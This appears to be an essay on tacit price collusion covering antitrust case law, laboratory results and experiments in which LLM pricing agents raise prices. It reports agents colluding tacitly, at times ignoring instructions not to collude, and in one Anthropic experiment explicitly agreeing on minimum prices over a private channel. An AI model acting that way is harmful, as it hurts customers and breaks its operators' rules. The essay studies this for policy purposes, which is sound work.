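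The formula requires a discount factor of only 0.75 for four sellers, which almost any business would meet, yet groups of four in the laboratory do not collude. This suggests that people fail because they cannot coordinate. The results do not set a firm limit for real markets, where firms have years to learn, staff who study their rivals full time and sometimes, as in Melbourne, excellent data.

The game theorist Reinhard Selten had drawn a different dividing line in a 1973 theoretical article, treating four sellers as few and six as many. In his model, each seller decides whether to join a cartel, and those who join are bound by its terms. Sellers are tempted to stay out because an outsider gets the high price without having to cut output.

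In a simplified version with the same market as before, four sellers who share the monopoly profit of 2,500 earn 625 each. If one stays out, the other three would earn 370 each by acting together but 400 each by giving up on the cartel. They give up, so the one who stayed out also earns 400, less than the 625 it would have earned by joining. Six sellers would earn 417 each in a full cartel. If one stays out, the other five still act together because that earns them 222 each instead of 204. The outsider earns 1,111, so every seller wants to be the outsider and the full cartel never forms.

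Selten's model allows four sellers to form a cartel, but its sellers can make binding promises. Huck and colleagues found that four sellers could not collude in the laboratory, where participants had to guess what the others would do.

### Parallel prices in American courts

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the main American law against price-fixing, bans every "contract, combination … or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. A plaintiff must therefore prove an agreement, so courts have had to decide when matching prices are evidence of one.

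In 1946 the Supreme Court came close to treating matching prices as sufficient proof of an agreement. Three cigarette makers with about 90% of the market had raised their list prices to the same figure on the same day, although their costs were falling, and the Court inferred a conspiracy. Eight years later, in *Theatre Enterprises*, the Court was more cautious and held that parallel behaviour does not conclusively establish an agreement. Several film distributors had refused to supply new releases to a suburban cinema, but each had its own reason to prefer downtown cinemas, which drew larger audiences.

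*Matsushita*, the 1986 television case, raised the burden on plaintiffs further. To reach a jury, they need evidence that "tends to exclude the possibility" that the defendants acted independently. Conduct that fits competition as well as it fits conspiracy is not enough. Such evidence has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it barely changes the prior probability of conspiracy. But the scheme alleged in *Matsushita*, selling at a loss for some twenty years, was improbable from the start. Bunda (2006), in *Monsanto, Matsushita, and “Conscious Parallelism”*, reports that Herbert Hovenkamp and Richard Posner criticized how lower courts apply this standard to ordinary price-fixing, where the prior may be much higher.

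In *Brooke Group* (1993), the Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful". It also compared the process to a minuet, and thought that the firms in an oligopoly (a market with only a few sellers) would struggle to bring it off however disciplined they were. The plaintiff in this predatory pricing case alleged that a rival cigarette maker had sold at a loss and planned to recover the money later through tacit collusion. The Court gave the difficulty of tacit collusion as a reason to doubt that plan, not as the reason tacit collusion is lawful.

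*Twombly* (2007) applied similar caution at the start of a lawsuit. A complaint must now contain facts that make an agreement plausible, and parallel conduct alone is not enough. Plaintiffs need these facts before they can demand the defendants' internal documents, where the best evidence of an agreement is likely to be.

Courts call the additional evidence "plus factors". Bunda lists those used by one federal appeals court: a motive to conspire, actions against a firm's own interest unless others did the same, and signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as meetings. The first two are also present in tacit collusion, so evidence of meetings and messages matters most. Kaplow calls a related difficulty the paradox of proof. When there are few sellers and prices are visible, an agreement is easier to maintain but also less necessary, so the firms best placed to collude have the least reason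 to risk talking to each other.

Rivals can break the law with much less than a formal deal. At a private dinner in the 1970s, a Washington estate agent announced a plan to raise commission from 6% to 7%, whatever other agents did. Several of them followed, and a court treated this as an agreement. In the early 1990s, airlines used a shared fare database to announce increases in advance, and postponed them if rivals did not announce increases too. The Justice Department objected that travellers could not buy tickets at these proposed fares, so the announcements mainly served the airlines. A 1994 settlement stopped most of these announcements. Sethi cites both cases as examples of "tacit agreement", in which rivals coordinate through an avoidable step that does little or nothing for customers.

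### The text message case

Four mobile networks sold 90% of American text messaging. Between 2005 and 2008, each raised its price for a single message to 20 cents, from as little as 2 cents, while costs fell. Posner (2015) wrote the appeals court's decision on whether a lawsuit over these increases, *In re Text Messaging Antitrust Litigation*, could go to trial. The court had allowed the case to proceed in 2010, and the plaintiffs had then spent three years looking for evidence. The strongest evidence they found was an email in which a T-Mobile employee called the company's latest price rise "colusive".

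Posner was not persuaded, because the employee had also written that T-Mobile did not have to follow "the other guys", which would be an odd thing to say if the companies had agreed. The email was consistent with tacit collusion, which is legal. The court ruled for the networks without a trial.

The price rises may not even have been tacit collusion. Panner (2018), in *Sorting the Collusive Goats from the Consciously Parallel Sheep*, points out that most customers had moved to monthly bundles. Those who still paid per message were unlikely to change networks over a few cents, so a network could gain from raising that price whether or not its rivals followed. T-Mobile charged 5 cents less than Sprint for most of the period without winning noticeably more customers. Panner represented Verizon in the case, but the argument is good. There is a plausible innocent explanation even though four companies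 raised the same price, by up to tenfold, while their costs were falling.

Courts now draw the same distinction between watching rivals and agreeing with them in cases about pricing software. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court found no unlawful agreement among hotels that subscribed to the same price-recommendation service.

European Union law draws a similar line in different words. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements, so it can apply to rivals who knowingly cooperate instead of competing, even if they never reach an agreement. Firms may still adapt intelligently to their rivals' observed or expected conduct. In the 1993 *Wood Pulp* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that parallel conduct does not prove a concerted practice unless collusion is the only plausible explanation. Kaplow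 (2024) sees the EU moving towards judging conduct by its economic substance instead of its form, though less strongly than the United States.

### Turner and Posner

American courts took much of their reasoning about parallel pricing from Donald Turner, a Harvard law professor. *Solving the Oligopoly Problem* (Lopatka, 1996) describes Turner's 1962 article on the subject as still influential more than thirty years later.

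Turner argued that a seller with few rivals behaves just as rationally as a seller with hundreds, but also considers how its rivals will react. If one of a hundred sellers doubles its output, it takes about 1% of each rival's sales, and they may not respond. In a market with three sellers, it takes half of each rival's sales, and they certainly will. "What specifically is to be enjoined?" Turner asked. A court that ordered a firm to ignore its rivals' reactions would be ordering it to run its business badly. People can agree through actions as well as words, and Turner did not claim that tacit collusion falls outside the ordinary meaning of "agreement".

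This reasoning applies only to markets with few sellers. Turner imagined two hundred producers who all keep the same price even though a fall in demand has left them working at 60% of capacity. Each could gain by cutting its price slightly, without fearing retaliation. Turner thought parallel pricing in such a market would be almost conclusive proof of an agreement. For markets with few sellers, he proposed a law to break up the largest firms, but Congress never passed it.

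Posner, then a young professor at Stanford, replied in 1969 that high prices are not an automatic result of having few sellers. Stigler's article had since shown how much can go wrong when sellers try to keep prices high. Posner argued that sellers who succeed have chosen to cooperate, and that the law can punish that choice. He compared them to someone who advertises a $10 reward for a lost dog and someone else who returns it, who make a contract without discussing it. In the same way, one seller offers to cooperate by cutting output, and the others accept by cutting theirs. Fines and damages could deter them without a judge having to tell them how to set prices.

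The experiments support Posner on the economics. Groups of three and four sellers colluded less readily than pairs, which would not happen if having few sellers automatically led to high prices. But a fine does not entirely avoid Turner's question, because a firm trying to obey a ban on tacit collusion has to know which prices are allowed, whereas it can obey the ban on price-fixing by not making agreements.

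Posner eventually accepted this. He defended his 1969 position for decades and then, according to Panner, abandoned it after Kaplow's 2013 book took a similar view. Hylton calls the change a "virtual volte-face". In the text message decision, Posner wrote that a ban on tacit collusion is not the law "and probably shouldn't be". Under such a ban, a seller might have to prove in court that it charged its costs plus a reasonable return, which would turn antitrust into the kind of price regulation once used for public utilities. A new competitor that charged the going rate would be breaking the law, so the ban might discourage entry that could bring prices down. Courts would also have to decide how hard firms must compete, for instance whether each must try to win over its rivals' most loyal customers.

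These objections are stronger against a ban that judges firms by their prices than against a narrower rule that prohibits a particular act, as the airline settlement did.

### Which reason does the tolerance rest on?

Sethi adds a problem of proof to Turner's concern about remedies. Courts cannot observe managers' reasoning, so they cannot tell tacit collusion from a shared rise in costs. Even if they could, Sethi sees only two possible remedies for ordinary tacit collusion. A court could stop firms from publishing their prices, or it could set prices itself. Either remedy would probably do more harm than the collusion. Customers also need to see prices, and the court accepted the point when the Martha's Vineyard stations asked whether they were supposed not to post theirs.

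In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, Riemer and colleagues instead argue that the law tolerates price matching without an agreement because it is difficult to do. They use this to answer the objection that machines should not face stricter rules than executives who do the same thing.

This is an incomplete account of what courts have said. Judges have mostly relied on the lack of an agreement, the ambiguity of parallel prices and the lack of a remedy. But the difficulty of tacit collusion still matters, because a rule that permits it does little harm if only pairs of sellers can manage it, and much more if groups of five can. Sethi makes the same point about pricing algorithms, which may sustain collusion in markets where people could not.

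The choice of justification decides what better agents would change. If the tolerance rests on difficulty, agents that coordinate well where people fail undermine it directly. Turner's argument could survive even if every agent colluded perfectly. To see why, let r be the fraction of the harm that a court's order would actually prevent. The authority should then condemn the conduct only if:

rpH > (1 − p)F

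If no court order would work, r is zero, and no increase in the probability of harm (p) or its cost (H) can justify condemnation. More capable agents raise both p and H, but they affect Turner's argument only if they also make an effective order possible.

Sethi thinks they do, because a court can tell a company to remove a rule from its software, retrain a model or stop using it, whereas it cannot tell a station owner to ignore the price across the road. Sethi also expects that experts can inspect or test the software, which would ease the problem of proof. All of this depends on separating the features that support collusion from those that help customers. Sethi quotes the economist Joseph Harrington, who judges that the two "seem quite distinct".

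Price matching shows why that may be difficult. A program that instantly matches every discount gives customers a lower price today, but rivals also learn from it that discounts are pointless. If a court orders the company to remove the program, its replacement will still have to respond to rivals, so Turner's question becomes which responses the court should forbid.

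## How well AI agents coordinate prices

Most experiments on pricing software use the same simulated market. Two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 each to supply. In every round both set a price at the same moment, and each of 100 potential customers buys from one seller or from neither. The fraction of customers who buy from seller i is:

qᵢ = exp((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) / [1 + Σⱼ exp((2 − pⱼ)/0.25)]

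Here pᵢ is that seller's price, the sum runs over all sellers, and the 1 represents customers who buy nothing. A cheaper seller wins more customers but never all of them, because some prefer the other product.

When both sellers charge the competitive price, 1.473, each earns 22.3 a round and neither can earn more by changing its price alone. When both charge the monopoly price, 1.925, which a single owner of both products would choose, each earns 33.8. As with the petrol stations, each seller is then tempted to undercut the other. If one drops to 1.65 while the other stays at 1.925, the first earns about 41 and the other earns less than 20.

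Profit gain measures how far the sellers have moved from competition towards monopoly:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Sellers who earn 28 each therefore have a profit gain of about 0.5. The measure can mislead when prices go above the monopoly level, because the sellers then lose so many customers that their profits fall. If both sellers charged 2.31, the profit gain would be only 0.15, even though customers would be worse off than under a monopoly. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) avoids this problem by applying the same formula to prices instead of profits.

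### Learning by trial and error

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested Q-learning programs in this market. Each program keeps a table estimating how much profit each price will eventually bring, given the sellers' recent prices. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tries one at random, and updates that price's estimate using the profit it earns. The programs started with no information about the market and could not communicate. Their prices ended up somewhat below the monopoly level and well above the competitive one.

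The programs had also learned to punish a price cut for a limited period, after which prices gradually returned to their old level. Calvano and colleagues regard this pattern as essential evidence of collusion, because high prices alone could mean that the programs had failed to learn how to compete. An earlier study by Waltman and Kaymak found that programs restricted their output even when they had no memory and so could not have punished anyone.

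The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to finish learning, although their prices began to rise much sooner. At one price change a day, 100,000 rounds would take 274 years.

Large language models largely remove this obstacle because they learn from huge amounts of text before they set any prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put agents running OpenAI's GPT-4 in the same market and instructed them in writing to maximise long-run profit. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), the agents raised prices above the competitive level within a few dozen rounds, though small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how far prices rose.

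### Two agents with instructions to maximise profit

In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, Riemer and colleagues tested pricing agents that ran on a small version of DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Each agent could see both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profits, and its instructions did not mention collusion. The agents began with a price history close to the competitive level, so they had to discover higher prices themselves. Over 300 rounds, they charged 1.67 on average and reached a profit gain of 0.44.

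Adding an instruction to avoid collusion left customers worse off. The average price rose to 1.90, close to the monopoly level, while the profit gain fell to 0.19. Two sellers who steadily charged 1.90 would have earned almost the full monopoly profit, so these agents' prices must have varied widely between sellers, rounds or runs. The agents seem to have become worse at pricing without becoming more competitive.

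The same model was not very good at pricing even without a rival. As the only seller, it earned only about 72% of the available profit. When told to maximise demand instead, it earned 88%, because it charged less. A general tendency to charge too much may therefore explain some of the high prices in the two-seller experiment, but not all of them, because the agents also earned more than competitive sellers would have.

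OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did better in both respects. Its agents reached a gain of 0.20 when told only to maximise profit, and they charged almost exactly the competitive price when also told to avoid collusion.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, ran a larger version of the same DeepSeek model and told each agent how much to value future profits. Two agents given a discount factor of 0.95 per round settled at an average price of 1.80, 22% above the competitive price. Two agents told to value only the current round's profits settled at 1.47, about the competitive price. This is good evidence of tacit collusion, because if the model were merely bad at pricing, there would be no reason for its prices to fall to the competitive level when future profits stopped mattering.

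The evidence is less clear for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, which Keppo and colleagues tested in five runs per condition. Two patient agents charged 2.31, well above the monopoly price. Two impatient agents charged 1.05, barely above cost, although they could have earned far more at 1.47. When told to avoid collusion, the patient agents charged only about 1.04. The prices moved in the expected direction each time, but much too far.

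Telling AI agents not to collude does not always work, even with newer models. Lee cites a 2026 experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which pairs of agents chose how much to produce. The instruction did not reduce collusion among the three models tested, which included GPT-5-mini. A company that gives its pricing agent such an instruction would need to test whether it works. The company may also have little reason to add one if collusion is profitable.

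### Adding more sellers

Keppo and colleagues found that their agents could collude in larger groups than people had in the laboratory. Prices were 36% above the two-seller competitive price with three agents, 11% with four and 3% with five.

These percentages understate the effect in the larger markets. More sellers mean more competition, so the competitive price itself falls as the market grows. The demand formula gives the right comparison for each market size:

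| Agents | Average price | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Rise above competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.93 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 15% |

By this measure, four agents raised prices about as much as two did. Five agents never settled on a stable price in 1,000 rounds. The figure for them is the average of the lowest price in the final round, which was still 15% above the competitive level.

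Three agents reached the full monopoly price. This may be partly luck, because the monopoly price with three sellers is exactly 2.00, and both people and language models gravitate to round numbers. One agent explained that $2.00 matched its competitors' prices. The agents might have missed a monopoly price of 1.87. Riemer and colleagues used a much smaller DeepSeek model, which reached a gain of only 0.15 with three sellers, down from 0.44 with two. Three of these agents reached 0.64 when explicitly told to collude, so they were evidently able to keep prices high but did not usually do so unprompted.

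Five agents failed to settle on a price because, like people, they struggled to agree on one without talking. Four agents needed an average of 542 rounds to agree, compared with 195 for two. Impatience does not explain the failure. The agents' instructions set a discount factor of 0.95, and about 0.62 would have been enough to hold the monopoly price in this market if they had followed the grim trigger strategy.

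### Why results for four sellers differ

Lee found much more collusion among four sellers for some models. The experiment used the cheapest models from four companies, with their reasoning turned off or set to a minimum: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek's Flash model. Each market ran for 200 rounds, and Lee repeated it 20 times. When all four sellers used the same model, the average results over the last 50 rounds were:

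| Model | Profit gain | Average price | Runs that settled (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |

Part of the apparent conflict with Keppo and colleagues comes from how they report their results. If all four of their agents charged the average price of 1.63, the profit gain would be about 0.57, which is lower than for Claude or Gemini but more than twice as high as for Lee's DeepSeek agents. Keppo and colleagues report that price as a rise of 11%, which sounds modest.

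Differences between the models probably explain much of the remaining gap. Profit gains in Lee's experiment ranged from below zero to 0.79 across models in the same market with the same instructions, a wider range than the difference between the two studies. The agents' memory, instructions and use of reasoning also differed between the studies. No one has changed these features one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

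Opening prices also affect coordination. Every Claude agent in every run opened at 2.50 and every Gemini agent at 3.00, both far above the monopoly price. The agents then cut their prices for up to 30 rounds and mostly stopped. Because four sellers using Claude started at the same high price, they never had to work out how to raise prices together, or who should go first and risk losing customers. They only had to stop undercutting each other early enough. In four of the 20 Gemini markets, the agents kept their prices at 3.00 throughout and earned less than half the competitive profit. In their written explanations, they described this as a stable, cooperative outcome.

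The high prices in these markets are vulnerable to undercutting. After round 30, Gemini agents responded to a new undercut by cutting their own price in the next round only 22% of the time, and Claude agents did so 18% of the time. Slower responses may have deterred some undercutting, but this is much weaker than the punishment that Calvano and colleagues observed. In a market with four sellers, a seller that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at the monopoly price raises its profit by about 70%. Prices stayed high mainly because the agents did not try this. A company that watched its profits closely or used a different model might try it.

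### When rivals use different software

Lee tested whether collusion depends on sellers sharing a model by mixing models within a market. If it does, mixed markets should be more competitive. Their average profit gain was 0.31, compared with 0.40 when all four sellers used the same model, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

The mix of models mattered more than the number of different ones. Two Gemini agents and two Claude agents reached a gain of 0.92, the highest in the experiment. Two Gemini agents with two DeepSeek agents reached 0.73, three times the gain in a market with only DeepSeek agents. But Claude with DeepSeek reached only 0.33, and a market with one agent from each of the four models reached 0.02. Lee attributes this pattern to Gemini starting at the highest price and stopping its cuts early, which leaves everyone at a higher price unless enough of the other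 agents pull it down first. The individual differences are uncertain, because after Lee corrected for multiple comparisons, only the result for the market with all four models remained statistically significant, and only on one of two tests.

The GPT agents kept changing their prices and prevented most markets from settling. When two of the four sellers used GPT, at most three runs in 20 became stable.

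The agents that kept prices high did not gain the most. In the markets that Gemini shared with DeepSeek, the Gemini agents charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek agents 1.79. The DeepSeek agents won more customers and had a gain of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for the Gemini agents. The Gemini agents rarely retaliated, so the gap persisted. An investigator who looked for the firm with the largest profits would therefore find the follower rather than the firm that led prices upwards.

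Keppo and colleagues found that other differences between sellers weakened collusion. A patient agent's price ended up 10% above the competitive price when its rival was impatient, instead of 22%. When one agent could not see its rival's past prices, the rise was only 7%. An agent facing a Q-learning program never reached a stable price, because the program kept changing its price without responding to the agent's attempts to hold a high price. But pairing a larger DeepSeek model with a smaller one made almost no difference to the final price, although the pair took more than twice as long to settle.

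The effect of hiding prices is larger than theory predicts. In Keppo and colleagues' model, suppose that a seller who cuts its price is caught with probability ρ in that round, and that the high price then collapses for good. If D is the profit from undercutting, M the profit from the high price and N the competitive profit, the seller will not cut its price as long as:

ρ ≥ (D − M)(1 − δ) / [δ(M − N)]

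With the profits in the standard market and a discount factor of 0.95, a 3 or 4% chance of noticing a price cut is enough to deter cheating. The agent without price data could have noticed a cut at least that often from its own falling sales. In a representative run, it held its price at 1.60 and did not respond when its rival tried charging more, so the rival settled at 1.55 and took some of its customers. The missing data seems to have mattered more because it kept the agents from finding a high price together than because it made cheating safe.

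These results partly support a policy of keeping competitors' data separate and encouraging competitors to use different software. But in the experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs running the same model. In a market with two sellers, using different vendors may therefore give little protection against collusion.

### Agents that can talk

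In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment on three to eight pricing agents with the same wholesale costs. Each agent's aim was to maximise its own profit, and no one had told them to cooperate. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. In the first round, one agent warned the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

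Such an agreement would be illegal if people made it, so the finding does not bear directly on the law's tolerance of tacit collusion. But it shows that companies cannot assume their agents will avoid an obviously unlawful agreement when they have the chance to make one. The finding also matters for larger markets, where agents that cannot communicate have more trouble settling on a price.

Anthropic also removed every direct channel between the agents and found that they matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list. It describes this as collusion too, but it did not publish the prices or profits. Without those figures, the matching prices are weak evidence of collusion, because sellers with identical costs would also match prices in a competitive market.

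Similar agents can also fail in the same way. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents playing a repeated game chose whether to cooperate or betray each other. They all adopted the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same moment, which lowered everyone's score. Rivals that use the same model may find a common price easily, but they may also all abandon it at once.

### Prices in real markets

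German petrol stations provide the best-known evidence from outside the laboratory. Lee cites a 2024 study by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu, which found that in local markets with two stations, margins rose after both adopted pricing software but not when only one did. If the software had raised margins just by predicting demand better, margins should also have risen for a single adopter. The pattern fits tacit collusion, although pairs in which both stations adopted the software may have differed in other ways from pairs in which only one did.

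Online shops offer similar evidence. By 2015 more than a third of the sellers in a sample of over 1,600 best-selling Amazon products had automated their prices, according to research that Calvano and colleagues cite. Lee mentions a 2022 study by Musolff that found pricing patterns on Amazon consistent with tacit collusion. Brown and MacKay (2023) found that every seller's prices can rise even when only some sellers have faster pricing technology.

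Pricing software can also lower prices. Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, describes evidence that landlords' software makes rents follow the market more closely, which can lower them in a downturn. In some theoretical models, better forecasts can weaken a cartel because members know when demand is about to be high and undercutting most profitable.

None of this evidence is about language-model agents. Companies have begun to use them, and Delta Air Lines has announced that it sets some domestic fares with generative AI. But Keppo and colleagues say such uses are too recent to have produced much public data. Field studies show that pricing software can raise margins in real markets, but not how much the newer agents will raise them.

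### How far the experiments can be trusted

Sceptics object that the simulated markets are too simple, because real sellers face changing costs, new competitors and unpredictable demand. Riemer and colleagues reply that real markets also have features that help collusion, such as seasonal patterns and rivals who know each other well. They also varied demand at random by up to 50%, and the profit gain stayed between 0.45 and 0.49. This is a useful test, but the agents could still see each other's prices, so the random changes could not hide a price cut. The test therefore doesn't cover the markets that worried George Stigler most, where sellers negotiate secret discounts and changes in demand can hide them.

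Riemer and colleagues also argue that no one can measure collusion precisely in real markets, because no one knows the true demand. This is a fair defence of using simulations, but field studies are still useful. The German research compared margins before and after stations adopted software, which did not require knowing the monopoly price.

Another objection is that much apparent collusion is incompetence. Lee cites several studies in which learning programs kept prices high because they explored too little or because of how their designers set them up to learn. Lee's own GPT agents are a clear example, as they drifted above the monopoly price and lost money by doing so. Keppo and colleagues answer that high prices hurt customers whatever causes them. That is true while the prices last, but Calvano and colleagues point out that companies are likely to drop software that badly fails to maximise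 profit. High prices that come from mistakes should therefore not last as long as those that make every seller richer.

The objection that AI agents take too long to learn to coordinate prices is much weaker now than it was in 2020. In Keppo and colleagues' study, pairs of patient agents settled in 195 rounds, or about six and a half months at one price change a day. Most of the Claude and Gemini markets settled within 30 rounds. The petrol retailers in David Byrne's study took about five years, though they were dealing with a real and more complicated market.

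### Which human limits are weaker

The evidence that AI agents can coordinate is strongest for settling on a price. Two agents can often do this without communicating, three sometimes can, and four can with certain models. People in laboratory experiments rarely managed it in groups larger than two. The comparison is rough because those people mostly chose quantities instead of prices. But in any type of market, copies of the same model have an advantage because they tend to make the same first guess, whereas people have to discover what their rivals are thinking.

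Small firms may gain more than large ones from using AI agents to coordinate prices. The petrol retailers that learned to collude in Byrne's study were big chains with pricing staff and years of practice. In Lee's experiment, the text a Claude agent wrote to set one price cost about a twentieth of a US cent. Two independent petrol stations could afford that, though they would also need to see each other's prices.

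There is less reason to think agents are better at noticing or punishing secret price cuts. The language-model agents in these experiments could nearly always see every rival's price, and collusion weakened when Keppo and colleagues hid that information from one agent. The most successful colluders in Lee's study seldom punished rivals.

The results also do not show that more capable agents will collude more. Most of the experiments used small or cheap models. GPT-5.4 colluded less than the small DeepSeek model and stopped when told to, but the larger DeepSeek model brought three sellers to the monopoly price, which the smaller one did not. For now, a regulator would learn more from testing the model and instructions that a company uses than from knowing how advanced its software is.

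## How hidden coordination is detected and deterred

In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion for a long-running cartel. MAN, one of the members, had revealed the cartel and received immunity from a fine of about €1.2 billion. Volvo/Renault, Daimler and Iveco also cooperated, and received reductions based on how early and how much they helped (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026, *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*).

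Leniency of this kind works by giving cartel members a reason to distrust each other. Suppose a member expects to earn another $15 million from the cartel, but would be fined $60 million if another member confessed first. Confessing gives up the $15 million and removes the risk of the fine, so it makes financial sense if the chance of another member confessing is above 25%. Once a cartel has collapsed, its members have no future profits to lose, so even a small risk of another member confessing is reason enough to confess. Harrington and Wei (2017), in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us*, give this as a reason why authorities may be more likely to discover a cartel just after it ends.

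By 2008, roughly two-thirds of the European Commission's recent formal charges in cartel cases rested on leniency applications, according to *Triggering Inspections* (2008).

Authorities learn of other cartels through documents, informants or complaints. After the chemical company Clariant bought a business from Hoechst, Clariant's managers found evidence that the business had belonged to a cartel, and reported it. An employee of Archer Daniels Midland helped the FBI film meetings of a cartel in lysine, an animal feed additive. Customers sometimes complain about suspicious prices, and Harrington and Wei expect industrial buyers to notice collusion more readily than shoppers do.

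Authorities can also search for cartels with statistical screens, which look for patterns that competition seldom produces, such as suppliers taking turns to win contracts. Screens can point investigators to a market but rarely prove that it has a cartel. Suppose 20 markets in 1,000 have a cartel, and a screen flags 80% of those and 5% of the rest. It would flag 16 markets with a cartel and 49 without one. Investigators would then need a confession or a document to tell them apart. Investigators found neither in Armidale, the Australian town with unusually stable petrol prices.

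### How often authorities catch cartels

Bryant and Eckard (1991), in *Price Fixing*, estimated that US authorities had at most a 13% to 17% chance of catching a given cartel in a given year. They based this on the lifespans of 184 cartels convicted between 1961 and 1988, since shorter lifespans probably mean that the authorities were catching cartels more quickly. Combe, Monnier and Legal (2008), in *Cartels*, applied a similar method to European Commission convictions since 1969 and got about 13%.

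Other researchers often quote these figures as the yearly chance that a cartel is caught. Harrington and Wei show that this is a mistake, because the method measures how quickly cartels end for any reason, and some collapse without help from the authorities. If λ is the yearly chance of collapse and ρ the yearly chance of discovery, a cartel survives the year with probability (1 − λ)(1 − ρ). Suppose the data show that 15% of cartels end each year. All of these combinations fit equally well:

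| Yearly chance of discovery | Yearly chance of collapse | Share of cartels ever discovered |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 5.6% | 67% |
| 5% | 10.5% | 33% |
| 1% | 14.1% | 7% |

The last column assumes that authorities are as likely to discover a cartel in the year it collapses as in any other year. It is impossible to tell from lifespans alone which row is right, so the published estimates are upper limits on the chance of discovery. They also do not measure how many cartels go undiscovered. A brief to a US appeals court cited these studies as evidence that more than two-thirds of conspiracies go undetected, which may be true but does not follow from the studies.

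Ormosi (2011), in *A tip of the iceberg?*, estimated the cartel detection rate with another method, borrowed from ecology. Researchers can estimate what share of a lake's fish a net catches by marking 100 fish, releasing them and using the net again. If the net brings up ten of the marked fish, it probably catches about 10% of the lake's fish. Ormosi treated companies that the European Commission had caught in a cartel as marked, and looked at how often the Commission caught them again. Between 1985 and 2005 the Commission caught 492 companies, 94 of them repeat offenders. The estimated detection rate was below 20% in all but three years, and often below 10%. The journal version (2014) used data on 588 companies caught up to 2009.

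Ormosi's model allows for the possibility that a company may change its behaviour after a conviction. It estimates that 29% of companies remained catchable in the year after a conviction, compared with 88% in other years. The estimate does not show whether the rest stopped colluding or became better at hiding it. It is also an upper limit, because companies that were never caught do not appear in the data.

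Ormosi summarises the result by saying that less than one-fifth of all cartels are discovered, but the estimates are yearly. Over seven years, a cartel with a 15% chance of discovery each year has a 68% chance of being caught, and one with a 5% chance has a 30% chance. The American Antitrust Institute, which campaigns for stronger enforcement, estimated in a comment on sentencing policy that authorities catch and convict cartels no more than 25% of the time (AAI 2014). A yearly rate of 15% is therefore a generous assumption, and 5% is well within the range the evidence supports.

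### How large a penalty has to be

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that people who weigh costs and benefits will commit an offence if they expect to gain more than they lose. A penalty deters them only if:

penalty ≥ gain / probability of punishment

The US sentencing guidelines estimate that price-fixers gain an average of 10% of the selling price. At that rate, a company with annual sales of $100 million would gain $10 million a year. If it has a 15% chance of being punished each year, the penalty must be at least $67 million to deter it. If the chance is 5%, the penalty must be at least $200 million.

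These are multiples of one year's gain because the probabilities are yearly. If 15% of cartels end each year, the average cartel lasts 6.7 years and earns this company $67 million in total. If every cartel ended in discovery, a fine equal to the total gain would be enough. If only a third did, as in the 5% row of the table, the fine would have to be three times the total gain.

The guidelines double the 10% estimate before using it to calculate a fine. A fine of twice the total gain would deter a company only if it had at least a 50% chance of being punished. Courts then adjust the amount, and companies may also have to pay damages to their customers, so the full penalty can be much larger. But the gain may also exceed 10%, and AAI (2013) urged the US Sentencing Commission to reconsider that figure.

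Monnier and Combe (2011), in *Fines against Hard Core Cartels in Europe*, compared fines with estimated gains in 64 European Commission decisions. They judged the fines to be moderate overall, whatever the probability of detection. Harrington and Wei cite a 2011 study by Allain and colleagues that disputes the claim that European fines are too low.

Connor and Miller (2018), in *Predictability of DOJ Cartel Fines*, found that US fines on members of international cartels rose with the harm the cartels did, but did not vary with the probability of detection as Becker's condition requires. So if AI agents made cartels harder to catch, American courts might not raise fines to compensate.

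Penalties prevent more harm by deterring cartels than detection does directly. Davies and Ormosi estimate that authorities detect at most a sixth of the harm cartels could do, and that deterrence prevents at least twice as much harm as detection removes.

Lawmakers cannot make up for rare detection by raising fines without limit. A company with $80 million in assets cannot pay $200 million, so raising the fine above $80 million would not deter it further. Bankrupting it would also leave its market with one fewer competitor. If small cartels faced the same ruinous fine as large ones, a company that had already joined one would have no reason to keep the overcharge low. Larger fines also make false positives more harmful, since an innocent company may stop matching its rivals' discounts for fear of being accused.

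Prison can deter managers whose companies could not pay a large enough fine. But prosecutors need a guilty person, and there may not be one if an AI agent did the coordinating.

Fining a company may not change how its agent sets prices. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, Riemer and colleagues added a "warden" agent that fined the pricing agents. The profit gain fell only from 0.44 to 0.39, well within the margin of error. This was a weak test, because the fines were a few percent of profits, far below what Becker's condition requires. Idowu and colleagues describe an experiment by Chica and colleagues in which Q-learning programs were penalized during training for pricing above the market average. Collusion fell close to zero as the penalty grew. A company that fears a fine can therefore build that risk into its agent's training, but it has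 to choose to do so.

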